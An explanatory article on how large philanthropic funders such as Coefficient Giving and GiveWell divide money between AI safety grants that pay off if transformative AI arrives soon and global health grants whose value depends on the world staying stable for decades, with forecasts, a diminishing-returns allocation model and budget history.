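# How large philanthropic funders divide money between early and late arrival of transformative AI

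## What does it mean for a funder to bet on early or late AI?

Large charitable funders pay for some work that produces benefits over several decades and depends on the world staying roughly as it is. They also pay for work that matters most if artificial intelligence (AI) changes the world within a few years. *Transformative AI* means AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. A person's *AI timelines* are the probabilities they give to different dates for its arrival. Someone with short timelines puts much of the probability within about the next ten years.

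Two grants show why the arrival date of transformative AI matters. In May 2025, the charity evaluator GiveWell (2025) recommended $1.4 million for Deworm the World, which helps governments treat schoolchildren for parasitic worms in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. The drugs are cheap, and the main reason to fund treatment is that it seems to raise children's incomes when they grow up. GiveWell bases its estimate of that effect mostly on one randomised trial in Kenya, which measured income about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. *Twenty Year Economic Impacts of Deworming* (Hamory, Miguel and colleagues, 2020) reports that people who had two to three extra years of deworming as children later earned 13% more per hour and spent 14% more.

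GiveWell has modelled this gain as starting eight years after treatment and lasting for forty, so a child treated in 2027 would benefit from 2035 to 2075. Of those 40 years, 25 come before transformative AI if it arrives in 2060, and none do if it arrives in 2030. The gain's value after that is hard to predict. A catastrophe would eliminate it, and widely shared wealth would make a 13% rise in a low wage matter much less. But the gain could keep some of its value, because healthier adults might also benefit more from an economic boom.

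In the other grant, Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, gave Stanford University $743,500 for AI interpretability research led by Professor Christopher Potts. Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside an AI system, so that people can check it for dangerous behaviour without relying only on its outputs. If transformative AI comes in the early 2030s, methods from a project like this could be among the few available to its builders. If it comes in 2070, other researchers will have had four decades to do the same work, probably with more money and on systems quite unlike today's.

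An earlier arrival of transformative AI doesn't always make the Stanford grant more valuable, though, because research that takes three years can't help with a system that arrives in one. Some AI safety grants also take years to produce results. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger recalls a $250,000 grant in 2019 to a students' side project that grew into MATS, a training programme that now takes several cohorts a year, each of around 100 people. That grant would have achieved very little if transformative AI had arrived in 2020.

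An *early-AI bet* is spending that is most valuable if transformative AI arrives soon, like the Stanford grant. A *late-AI bet* is spending whose value depends on the world continuing much as it is for decades, like the deworming grant. Neither term describes what the funder believes. A funder may think early arrival unlikely and still make an early-AI bet because the consequences would be so large. Berger explains his organisation's first interest in AI safety this way in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith 2026).

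Causes don't divide neatly into early-AI and late-AI bets either. Giving antibiotics to infants in Burkina Faso saves some of their lives this year, whatever happens in 2035, although most of the years they gain come later. Developing maize that makes its own fertiliser is a much purer late-AI bet, since it is at least a decade from reaching farmers' fields, according to the Gates Foundation's *The road to 2045*.

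### Three decisions that timelines can change

A funder that comes to expect transformative AI sooner may reconsider which causes to fund, which projects to fund within a cause, and how fast to spend.

A funder's bet on early or late AI is most visible in its choice of causes. EA Funds, which pools donations and makes grants from them, is closing its Long-Term Future Fund and opening a Transformative AI Fund. For now, the new fund will support work on biological and nuclear risks only where those risks intersect with AI.

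A funder can also change what it funds within a cause without changing that cause's budget. In June 2026 Coefficient Giving invited proposals on global health in an era of transformative AI, with grants ranging from under $100,000 to over $1 million. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), a notice to the university's researchers, notes that the call seeks projects that study, govern or prepare for AI's effects on society, rather than health projects that merely use AI.

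A funder's views on AI can also affect how fast it spends. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell's recommendations for that year from $175 million to $1 billion, mainly because it expects much more money to be available later, from both Good Ventures and other donors. AI was a secondary reason. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) argues that transformative AI, if the world handles it safely, could make everyone so much richer that global health needs less charity, which is a reason to spend a fixed health budget sooner.

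Short timelines can therefore reduce a foundation's total health budget while raising its annual health spending. Suppose a foundation plans to spend $1 billion on health evenly over 20 years, or $50 million a year. It comes to expect transformative AI soon, so it moves $200 million of that money to AI safety and decides to spend the remaining $800 million over eight years. Its annual health spending doubles to $100 million, although its total health budget falls by a fifth. Anyone who looked only at the annual health figures would conclude that the foundation had become more confident that transformative AI would arrive late.

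Funders rarely label their budgets by timeline, so outsiders have to infer the split from grants and from the reasons that funders publish, and both are patchy. *AI safety funder bulletin*, for example, estimates Coefficient Giving's AI spending from the public grants of two of its funds and has no figure for the non-public total. A budget also may not reflect a single forecast. Coefficient Giving says that Berger and Otis Reid, who runs its global health work, have different timelines.

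Spending can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI. GiveWell says it is gradually withdrawing from deworming because these small grants take up a lot of staff time and it has limited confidence in the value of continued treatment. In Kenya, the share of people with intestinal worms fell from about 32% in 2012 to about 6% in 2021–22. Someone looking only at spending totals might read the withdrawal as a retreat from late-AI bets. A funder's published reasons are better evidence than a change in its totals, though it may not publish all of them.

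### The funders

**Coefficient Giving**, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, advises Good Ventures and a growing number of other donors. It directed over $1 billion in 2025, and Smith reports that it is on track for $2 billion in 2026. It funds AI safety and global health and wellbeing (GHW), its name for everything outside global catastrophic risks. It has backed both kinds of grant described above. It recommended the gift to Stanford, and GiveWell's *Evidence Action's Deworm the World* records a $4.4 million deworming grant from it in March 2024.

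**GiveWell** looks for the most cost-effective ways to save and improve lives in poor countries and directs donors' money to them. It reports $418 million of grants in 2025 and expects to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026 (*Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment*, 2026). A good part of that money comes from Coefficient Giving, so adding the two organisations' totals would count some dollars twice.

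**The Gates Foundation** plans to spend $200 billion over 20 years, an average of $10 billion a year, and close by the end of 2045. Most of the money goes to maternal and child health and infectious disease.

The smaller funders include **Founders Pledge**, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, and **EA Funds**, which makes early-stage grants. Founders Pledge moved about $180 million in 2025, up from about $25 million in 2022, according to the newsletter *August 2026* (2026). The **OpenAI Foundation** is new and very large, and its interests include AI resilience and using AI against disease. Smith cites an estimate that the planned stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets.

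### Discount rates, funding bars and absorptive capacity

A *discount rate* is the yearly percentage by which a model reduces the value of a future benefit. GiveWell has used 4%, at which a benefit 20 years away counts for a little under half of the same benefit today. A funder who thinks transformative AI may prevent later benefits or make them negligible by comparison has a reason to use a higher rate, which makes bets on late AI look worse.

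A *funding bar* is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which a funder will still make a grant. GiveWell states its bar as a multiple of a benchmark based on giving cash to poor households. In 2026 it lowered the bar from 8 times the benchmark to 6 times, which it estimates may allow around $90 million of grants that year that it would otherwise have turned down. Coefficient Giving's bar for global health and wellbeing has dropped from about 2,000x to about 1,000x, where 1,000x means that each dollar must do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For a health programme, that means $100 for each year of healthy life. Coefficient Giving estimates that its 1,000x is roughly 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark.

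The bar for funding falls as spending rises because funders back the best opportunities first, an effect economists call diminishing returns. A funder who spends faster because it expects transformative AI soon should therefore expect each extra dollar this year to do less good than the one before.

*Absorptive capacity* is how much money a field or organisation can use well in a given period. Charities have to hire people, draw up bigger plans and move into new regions before they can use a much larger grant well. This limit matters more in AI safety, because building an organisation takes years and transformative AI may arrive sooner. Coefficient Giving says it must choose in 2026 between giving more to existing grantees and starting new groups that could take much larger sums in 2027 and 2028. Choosing the new groups is a small bet that money spent in 2028 will not come too late to help.

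### When do forecasters expect it?

Published forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive range from next year to the middle of the century. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record at prediction). About 1,900 people have entered forecasts on the main question about general AI on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make a forecast.

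The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts every few months. In August, it slightly shortened the timelines in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), as *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains. It shortened them much more on 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

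| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Event | Central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 2047, if before 2100 |
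| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AGI | 2050, if before 2100 |

The forecasts of 2027 and 2050 differ partly because forecasters disagree and partly because they are forecasting different things. The automated coder and the superhuman researcher are both milestones for work inside a few companies. An automated coder exists once a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A superhuman researcher exists once the company would prefer AI researchers alone to the best human team without AI.

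The institute's AGI is a good deal more demanding. It must beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The 2050 date also assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, to which the median expert gives 80%. Combining the two figures gives about a 40% chance by 2050 and moves the point at which AGI becomes more likely than not to the late 2050s. (This is rough, since it multiplies medians from separate questions.)

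None of these events is transformative AI as defined above. The survey's closest question is about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to an effect like that of electricity, 24% to one like that of agriculture, and 11% to one on the scale of the rise of humans. The experts' average estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 is therefore 35% if only the last two count as transformative, or 70% if an effect like that of electricity also counts.

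Economic forecasts are more modest. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public to assume rapid AI progress up to 2030. Klement reports in *How fast is AI going to develop?* that, under this assumption, only the AI industry insiders expected economic growth above 4% a year.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours' review of the expert forecasts a funder might use, finds that every group has shortened its estimates in recent years and that none looks especially reliable. One weakness of the later dates is that forecasters have recently underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, while experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred.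 In the institute's own survey, for example, experts and superforecasters both gave median forecasts of about three and a half hours for the length of software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. A model had already reached three hours and six minutes before the survey closed in May.

The 2027 date has a different problem, as it relies heavily on an estimate that outsiders mostly cannot check. In a report of 5 November, METR, a research group that measures AI capabilities, estimated that AI progress at Anthropic is running at about twice its historical rate. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain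 errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the result. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

A funder can use different dates for different grants. The case for the Stanford grant depends on when AI systems become powerful enough to be dangerous, and forecasts about automated researchers are fairly direct evidence about that. The case for the deworming grant depends on when life and work change for people in rural Kenya, which may happen within months of that point or take decades. A funder could fully accept the 2027 forecast and still expect a child treated that year to be living on an ordinary wage in 2040.

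## Why would a large funder split its money instead of backing one cause?

Suppose a foundation thinks there is a 30% chance that transformative AI will arrive early enough for its AI safety grants to matter. That is close to the 35% chance that experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave, on average, to AI having at least as large an effect as agriculture by 2040. The foundation's health grants, which assume AI arrives late, are more likely to matter. But each further health grant does less good than the one before, so at some point an AI safety grant with a 30% chance of mattering becomes a better use of the money.

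### How diminishing returns set the split

A hypothetical foundation spends x on AI safety, which does good only if transformative AI arrives early, and y on health, which does good only if it arrives late. The probability of early arrival is p. The safety spending does x^(1−η)/(1−η) units of good if AI arrives early, and the health spending does y^(1−η)/(1−η) if it arrives late, where η (eta) measures how fast returns diminish. These formulas would divide by zero when η is exactly 1, so economists use log x and log y instead. When η is above 1, the totals are negative, but only the differences between them matter.

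The split depends on how much good one more dollar does in each cause. This is the slope of that cause's curve, which is x^(−η) for AI safety and y^(−η) for health. With η = 0, the last dollar does as much good as the first. With η = 1, doubling a cause's budget halves the good the next dollar does, and with η = 2, doubling it cuts that good to a quarter.

The foundation has to choose before it knows when AI will arrive, so it multiplies each slope by the probability of that scenario. One more dollar is worth p × x^(−η) in AI safety and (1−p) × y^(−η) in health. If the AI safety figure is higher, the foundation should move a dollar there from health, and if it is lower, it should move a dollar the other way. It can't improve the split any further once the two figures are equal, which happens when

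x/y = (p/(1−p))^(1/η)

With p = 0.3, p/(1−p) is about 0.43. If η = 1, AI safety gets 43 cents for every dollar that health gets, or 30% of the budget. If η = 0.5, the foundation squares 0.43 to get 0.18, and AI safety's share is about 16%. If η = 2, it takes the square root, 0.65, and the share is about 40%. With constant returns (η = 0), there is no reason to split, and health gets everything.

| η | Value of the next dollar after a cause's budget doubles | AI safety share, p = 0.3 | AI safety share, p = 0.6 | AI safety share, p = 0.3, if it does 5 times as much good per dollar |
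|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 71% | 16% | 69% | 82% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 60% | 68% |
| 2 | 25% | 40% | 55% | 59% |

When returns diminish faster, the best split is closer to half and half and depends less on AI timelines. If the foundation doubles its probability of early AI from 30% to 60%, the AI safety share rises from 16% to 69% if returns diminish slowly (η = 0.5), but only from 40% to 55% if they diminish quickly (η = 2). So a funder that barely changes how it divides its budget after its timelines shorten may still take AI seriously but believe that both causes run out of good grants quickly.

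The last column of the table allows for a difference in cost-effectiveness. If AI safety does k times as much good per dollar as health at the same level of spending, the foundation multiplies p/(1−p) by k before applying the exponent. At k = 2.33, the advantage makes up for the lower probability, and the best split is even for any η above zero. A very large advantage moves most of the budget to AI safety despite diminishing returns. If AI safety is 100 times as cost-effective, health gets 13% of the budget when η is 2 and less than a thousandth of it when η is 0.5.

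Splitting doesn't always help much. With p = 0.3, equal cost-effectiveness and η = 0.5, the best split does only about 9% more good on average than giving everything to health. The model also overstates the difference between the two causes, since a malaria net can save a child's life this year no matter when AI arrives. If half the value of the health work survives an early arrival, the best share for AI safety at η = 1 falls from 30% to about 26%.

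### Equal marginal returns

Economists call the condition behind the formula *equal marginal returns*, which means that the last dollar given to each cause does the same amount of good. Suppose the foundation has $100 million and η is 1. If it splits the money evenly, the next million dollars does 0.6 units of good in AI safety and 1.4 in health. Moving $20 million from AI safety to health brings both figures to 1.0, and moving any more would reduce the total good.

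The rule applies to the last grants in each cause, so the best AI safety grant can still be far better than the best health grant. In principle, it sets the same funding bar for every cause. In his 2025 letter, Berger writes that Coefficient Giving has long tried to equalise marginal returns within causes and sometimes across them.

He also thinks his staff should now give the rule less attention. Nearly every Coefficient Giving fund has a larger budget in 2026, and many of its best grants were far above the funding bar but became possible only after staff recruited a founder or helped build an organisation. Comparing borderline grants leaves staff less time to create grants like those. Some choices between causes are still zero-sum, though, and the formula is for those.

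### Guessed curves and other funders' money

To use the formula, a funder needs a value for η. The best-known figure comes from a guess by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, about its own grants. In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), he wrote that giving ten times as much to causes like AI risk and farm animal welfare might achieve only about twice as much good. That corresponds to an η of about 0.7, which would put the AI safety share at 23% when p is 0.3.

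Karnofsky applies the guess that ten times the money does twice the good to ten approaches to giving, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. A funder that splits its money evenly achieves 5 units of good with the best approach and 9 with the rest, for a total of 14. If it gives all the money to the best approach, it achieves only 10. Backing that approach alone would beat an even split if it were more than nine times as good as each of the others. If the same relationship holds at lower levels of spending, the funder does best by giving the strongest approach about 53% of its money and each of the others about 5%, which achieves 15.7 units.

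Returns also diminish at different rates in different causes. Karnofsky saw little sign of diminishing returns in cash transfers to poor people, because there are so many people to give to. If the late-AI cause has constant returns, the formula no longer gives a fixed percentage. The funder should spend on AI safety until the next dollar there does no more good than a cash transfer, and give the rest as cash. A funder that doubled its budget would then spend no more on AI safety than before.

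The amount of good that extra money can do in a cause also changes over time. In 2016 Karnofsky thought that tens of millions of dollars a year could probably fund the best opportunities in a field like AI safety over the next decade or so. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave $157 million to technical AI safety alone, more than three times its 2024 figure. According to Berger, more capable AI systems had made safety experiments more productive, and the main obstacle was now a shortage of money and skilled people rather than of useful research ideas. A split that was right in 2016 could therefore have been wrong by 2025, even if the funder's AI timelines had not changed.

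Other funders' money can matter even more, because returns depend on everything a cause receives. Suppose that η is 1 and p is 0.3, so AI safety should get 30% of all the money going to the two causes. A foundation with $100 million finds that other funders spend $300 million on health and $20 million on AI safety. AI safety should then get 30% of the $420 million total, or $126 million. That is $106 million more than other funders give it, so the foundation should give its entire budget to AI safety. If other funders then raise their AI safety spending to $150 million, the target becomes $165 million, and the foundation should give AI safety only $15 million, or 15% of its budget, even though its beliefs about AI haven't changed. This assumes that other funders choose grants about as well as the foundation does and don't react to its decisions. If many of the donors who become rich from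 Anthropic and OpenAI favour AI safety, a change of this size could happen within a few years.

### Worldview diversification

Much of Karnofsky's essay concerns a different reason to split, worldview diversification, which means putting substantial resources behind every worldview that the funder finds highly plausible. He uses *worldview* to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. The beliefs can be about facts, morality or method, such as how far to trust a speculative calculation. Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews that now guide the funder's work: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and a worldview that includes animals.

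Karnofsky begins with the case against his own position, using farm animals as an example. In 2016 GiveWell estimated that a malaria charity could save a year of human life for about $100. Open Philanthropy estimated that campaigns to free hens from cages could improve a year of a hen's life by an equivalent amount for about one cent. If a chicken matters as much as a person, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If a person matters 10 to 100 times as much as a chicken, the campaigns still do 100 to 1,000 times as much good. If chickens don't matter, the campaigns do no good. The two causes would be about equally good only within a narrow range of moral views, so a funder who knew the right view would probably back just one.

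Karnofsky accepts that a philanthropist should be willing to risk achieving nothing for a good enough chance of achieving a lot, but he still favours splitting, partly for fairness. He imagines people with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich. They might agree that whoever ends up with most of the money will spend some of it on the others' causes. On his guess about returns, someone who kept only a tenth of the money for their own cause would still achieve half as much there as if they had kept it all, while the others would gain enormously.

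Splitting also lets a funder change its mind later. Hiring experts and building up a field take years, so a funder that ignores a cause today can't quickly spend large sums on it in 2030. Open Philanthropy's history is some evidence for this. Cari Tuna says in Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* that for most of her time in philanthropy she cared most about global health, and that she didn't fully share her colleagues' urgency about AI until years of rapid progress persuaded her. Because the organisation had funded AI safety since 2015, it already had staff and grantees to build on. But this is one case seen in hindsight, and the reasoning better supports keeping a small team in a cause than giving that cause a large share of the budget.

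A funder may also split its money for the sake of its reputation. Working in several causes lets it advise donors with different values and makes its motives easier for outsiders to see. In a January 2018 update, Open Philanthropy expected to set aside about 10% of its money for "straightforward charity", which helps people in need without relying on exotic or speculative claims. Karnofsky thought that a version of himself who knew less about AI risk would distrust a funder that did none of this work. The other board members agreed that the allocation was important but generally didn't share his reasoning, and some of them might have worried more about the organisation deceiving itself.

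Funding several causes also helps a funder judge its own record. Most efforts to prevent a catastrophe produce no visible result, even when they are well chosen. A funder with ten very different long shots can reasonably hope that at least one will succeed. If none does, the funder has some evidence that its judgement is poor.

None of these reasons matters much for someone giving $1,000, who has no staff to build up and gives too little to push a cause into diminishing returns.

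### Can one formula cover different moral views?

A funder might try to avoid worldviews altogether by giving each moral view a probability and calculating an average, but the answer can depend on the unit used to measure value. In its 2018 update, Open Philanthropy considers a funder who sees a 50% chance that a chicken's interests matter 1% as much as a person's, and a 50% chance that they don't matter at all. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5% of a person on average, so helping 300,000 chickens is better than helping 1,000 people.

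Now suppose the funder measures value in chickens. A person is worth 100 chickens if chickens matter and, say, a billion if they hardly matter. The average is about 500 million, so helping one person is better than helping 300,000 chickens. The funder has reversed its conclusion without changing its beliefs in any important way. Karnofsky found the calculation in human lives more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing it.

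Disagreement about AI timelines doesn't create this problem by itself, because the arrival date is a matter of fact. A funder can measure both kinds of bet in deaths prevented among people alive today. A project that reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by one in a million would prevent about 8,000 deaths on average, which the funder could compare directly with the deaths prevented by malaria nets. Estimating such a small reduction would be very hard, but that is an ordinary difficulty with evidence.

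The moral disagreement is over how much to count people who would live in later centuries. Karnofsky wrote in 2018 that there was easily a 10% chance he would come to regard preventing extinction as worth at least a trillion times more than a count of lives saved today would imply. If a funder uses a multiplier anywhere near that large, k becomes so large that almost nothing is left for health, even when η is 2.

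Coefficient Giving now considers the lack of a common unit for comparing moral views its most compelling reason to split its money, ahead of diminishing returns. It divides money largely according to how credible it finds each worldview, and admits that this won't do the most good by any single standard. It also acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether moral views can be compared. If they can, its main argument fails and the case for splitting again depends on diminishing returns.

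### Should a strict maximiser split less?

Some philosophers think a funder should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Under their rule, called maximising expected choiceworthiness, the funder would score each option according to every moral theory, weight the scores by its confidence in each theory, and choose the option with the highest total. A funder following this rule can still split its money when returns diminish, but a theory under which the stakes are enormous can determine where nearly the whole budget goes, even if the funder thinks that theory is probably wrong. Michael Plant argues in Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* that the rule pushes donors towards a fanatical focus on the long-term future.

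Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant have since tried to give splitting a stronger justification in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025). They start from the intuition that someone who is 40% confident in a moral theory should spend 40% of their money as it recommends. They believe that Moskovitz and Tuna have promised billions on apparently similar grounds, although no existing philosophical account supported the practice.

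Kaczmarek and colleagues also show how a simple proportional split can go wrong. In their example, Jane is torn between a theory on which more births are good and another on which they are bad. If she gives half her savings to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, the effects cancel out. Paying for malaria nets would be better according to both theories. They therefore propose that donors imagine a representative for each theory and ask what the representatives would agree to if they bargained. Malaria nets and AI safety research rarely work against each other, so this flaw matters less when a funder divides money between late-AI and early-AI bets.

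*A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, leaves open whether bargaining is better than maximising. Their bargaining model behaved well in many respects, but so did a version of the maximising rule that uses the structure of moral theories to set the exchange rate between them. An earlier draft tentatively favoured maximising. A large funder could therefore reasonably split its money for moral reasons, but philosophers haven't yet shown that it should.

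A more practical objection applies even if moral views have no common unit. Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, points out that fixed annual budgets for each cause can waste money by every standard. Suppose a funder gives health and AI safety $10 million each, every year. In the first year, another million dollars would save 200 lives in health or pay for 5 good projects in AI safety. In the second year, it would save 100 lives or pay for 10 projects. If the funder moves a million dollars from AI safety to health in the first year and a million back in the second, it saves 100 more lives and pays for 5 more projects than it would with fixed budgets, without having to decide how many lives a project is worth.

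Sempere recommends estimating the relative value of work in different causes, then equalising marginal returns across causes and years. He acknowledges that such estimates are very rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future, but thinks better ones would cost under $10 million, a small sum for a funder with tens of billions.

In 2018, Open Philanthropy argued that stable budgets help specialist staff to plan and spare the organisation from comparing every grant with every alternative when the people who understand one cause know little about the others. It also preferred to change budgets gradually, especially when cutting them. These are good reasons not to move money every few months, but weaker reasons to keep the same split for years after the opportunities have changed. A funder could get most of the gain that Sempere describes by reviewing its budgets every two or three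 years.

AI timelines make this objection more pressing. If a funder sets its budgets only by how plausible it finds each moral view, AI safety gets the same share whether transformative AI is due in 2030 or 2060. To deal with this kind of problem, Open Philanthropy suggested imagining deals between worldviews. The worldview focused most on the long-term future would get extra money if the risk of civilisation collapsing within 100 years rose above an agreed level, and the one focused most on people alive today would get extra if the risk fell below another agreed level.

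Both sides can gain from such a deal. Suppose that high and low risk are equally likely, and that a dollar for reducing catastrophic risk does three times as much good when risk is high as when it is low. A dollar for health does the same good in either case. The health side agrees to give up $10 million if risk turns out high and receive $12 million if it turns out low. It gains $1 million on average. The long-term side loses $1 million on average, but it has more money when each dollar does three times as much good, so it also does more good on average.

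One organisation represents both sides of the negotiation, so it still has to decide what terms they would have accepted. Sempere objects that negotiated terms depend on arbitrary things such as bargaining skill, and that a funder would probably do better to ask itself directly how much it values each outcome. In 2018, Karnofsky used the idea of such a negotiation to argue for giving a larger share of the money to long-term causes. He argued that if Open Philanthropy was right about transformative AI, the opportunities to influence the long-term future were better than anyone would have expected before looking into it, and other philanthropists were mostly ignoring them.

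## How does Coefficient Giving divide its budget as its view of AI changes?

In 2018 Open Philanthropy expected to give at least half of its money to work on the long-term future. AI safety and biosecurity now get about half of what Coefficient Giving commits in a year, up from about 30% in 2024. Its leaders have come to expect transformative AI sooner, which explains part of the rise. They also have much more money to give away, and they approve grants much faster than they used to.

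### The split since 2018

The 2018 plan divided money into "buckets", one for each worldview. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* describes three buckets. The long-termist bucket is for civilisation's future, the second is for people's lives over a shorter period, and the third covers the same shorter period but also gives animals significant moral weight.

Open Philanthropy expected long-termist work to get at least 50% of the available capital. The roughly 10% for straightforward charity would probably go to GiveWell's recommendations. It also planned to spend at least $50 million a year each on policy and scientific research, whichever worldview those grants served. It left most of the other shares open. Staff might each estimate answers to the main moral and factual questions, then discuss their differences, but Tuna and Moskovitz would make the final decision.

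| Year | Total | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | Biosecurity | Everything else | AI and biosecurity share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 plan | Not set | Not set | Not set | Up to 50% | At least 50%, with other long-term causes |
| 2024 | About $670 million | $168 million | $30 million | About $470 million | About 30% |
| 2025 | Over $1 billion | $351 million | $65 million | About $600 million | About 40% |
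| 2026 | Over $2 billion | On track for over $1 billion | Over $150 million by September | Over $1 billion | About half |

The AI and biosecurity figures come from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post by the head of those programmes at Coefficient Giving. Several of the other figures are rough calculations. Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, up more than 50% from 2024, so the 2024 total was probably about $670 million. That is close to the 2022 total of over $650 million in its *Annual Reviews*. The budget has roughly tripled since 2024.

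"Everything else" is mostly global health and wellbeing, but it seems to include AI policy, because the AI figures cover only technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and building up organisations). So the full share for catastrophic risks is probably a few percentage points higher than the table shows.

The total for 2026 is the least certain figure. Smith reports $2 billion, but the amounts for AI safety (over $1 billion), biosecurity (over $150 million) and GiveWell's recommendations ($1 billion) add up to more than that, without counting farm animals or scientific research. Berger also told Smith in late August that Coefficient Giving had already spent more than twice as much as in all of 2025. If the rest of its work costs $350 million, the total is $2.5 billion, and AI and biosecurity get 46% of it.

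The low share in 2024 doesn't prove that Open Philanthropy had dropped its 2018 plan, because the 50% was a share of capital and the plan allowed money in each bucket to be saved if better opportunities were expected later. Still, the largest share of Tuna and Moskovitz's giving up to about the end of 2025 had gone to cost-effective global health work, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*.

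### Why was AI safety spending so low in 2024?

Open Philanthropy took early transformative AI seriously long before it spent heavily on AI. In 2016, Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. In 2024, the organisation gave $46 million to technical AI safety research, about 7% of its total giving.

Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, called that rate of spending too slow and said that his organisation was now trying to catch up. His main reasons were that it had struggled to hire senior people and had failed to find an outside expert to run the technical programme. Earlier technical grants had also produced disappointing results, and staff were slow to notice that better AI systems were making this research more useful. He did not list doubts about early AI among the main reasons. A funder can believe that a problem is urgent and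 still spend little on it if it has nobody to find grants or thinks the available ones are poor.

Peter Favaloro took over the programme in late 2024, and his team invited proposals for technical research, planning to give at least $40 million over the following months. In 2025 it gave $157 million across more than 200 grants, an average of less than $800,000 each.

That more than tripled the 2024 figure, but technical research is only one part of the AI work. The wider category in the table, which also covers security and fieldbuilding, roughly doubled over the same period. Without technical research, it grew from about $122 million to $194 million, or 59%. Quoting only the technical figures would make the change in 2025 look larger than it was.

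### What did Berger change his mind about?

Berger worked mostly on global health and wellbeing before he ran the whole organisation, and at first he doubted that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. At the start of each of the last few years, he thought AI progress wouldn't necessarily slow down, but on some level expected it to.

In Coefficient Giving's letter of March 2026, he writes that people with short timelines have made much more accurate predictions than he has. Continued fast progress increasingly looks to him like "the default path rather than an aberration". He cites new models that passed benchmarks much sooner than most forecasters expected, and AI systems that now do large pieces of software engineering, including some of the work on Anthropic's products. He admits in a footnote that people extrapolate recent trends in just this way during financial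 bubbles.

His colleagues have moved in the same direction. The head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking says her timelines have shortened because of rapid progress, AI companies' revenue growth and her daily use of AI. In April, her deputy, George Rosenfeld, wrote to his family and friends to explain why AI could transform the world in the coming years. Coefficient Giving published the letter as *A Personal Letter from George Rosenfeld on Transformative AI* (Rosenfeld, 2026). These people work together and follow much the same evidence, so their agreement is weaker support for short timelines than if they had reached their views separately.

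Neither Berger nor the head of AI grantmaking gives a date or a probability, so readers cannot check whether the budget has moved by the right amount for the change in their beliefs.

Despite Berger's new view, Coefficient Giving spreads its AI grants over projects that would help in many different futures, not only those in which transformative AI arrives early. He says it has no single theory of how to make AI go well. Most of its AI teams specialise by subject and hedge across different timelines.

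The exception is a team that Claire Zabel set up in 2025 to plan for transformative AI within the next few years. According to her Coefficient Giving staff profile, the team's job is to find and carry out new projects that would be especially helpful if transformative AI comes soon. Zabel previously ran the programme that trains and supports people to work on catastrophic risks. In March 2026 she was still hiring and sorting through possible projects. Ajeya Cotra, who used to manage the technical safety grants, had begun similar planning in 2024 but left Coefficient Giving in 2025.

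This arrangement makes sense for a funder that is unsure when transformative AI will arrive. A team planning for every timeline might undervalue a project that would be useless after 2029, while a separate team can judge it by how much it would help if AI came in 2028. But the size of the AI budget doesn't show how heavily Coefficient Giving is betting on AI arriving in the next few years, because its head of AI grantmaking thinks most of the work is worth doing even if transformative AI arrives late.

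### Why did Berger warn that AI giving might not rise much in 2026?

Berger hoped that AI giving would grow dramatically in 2026 but warned that it might not. Choosing between existing grantees and new groups also meant deciding how to use scarce staff time, because a new group takes far more work per dollar at first.

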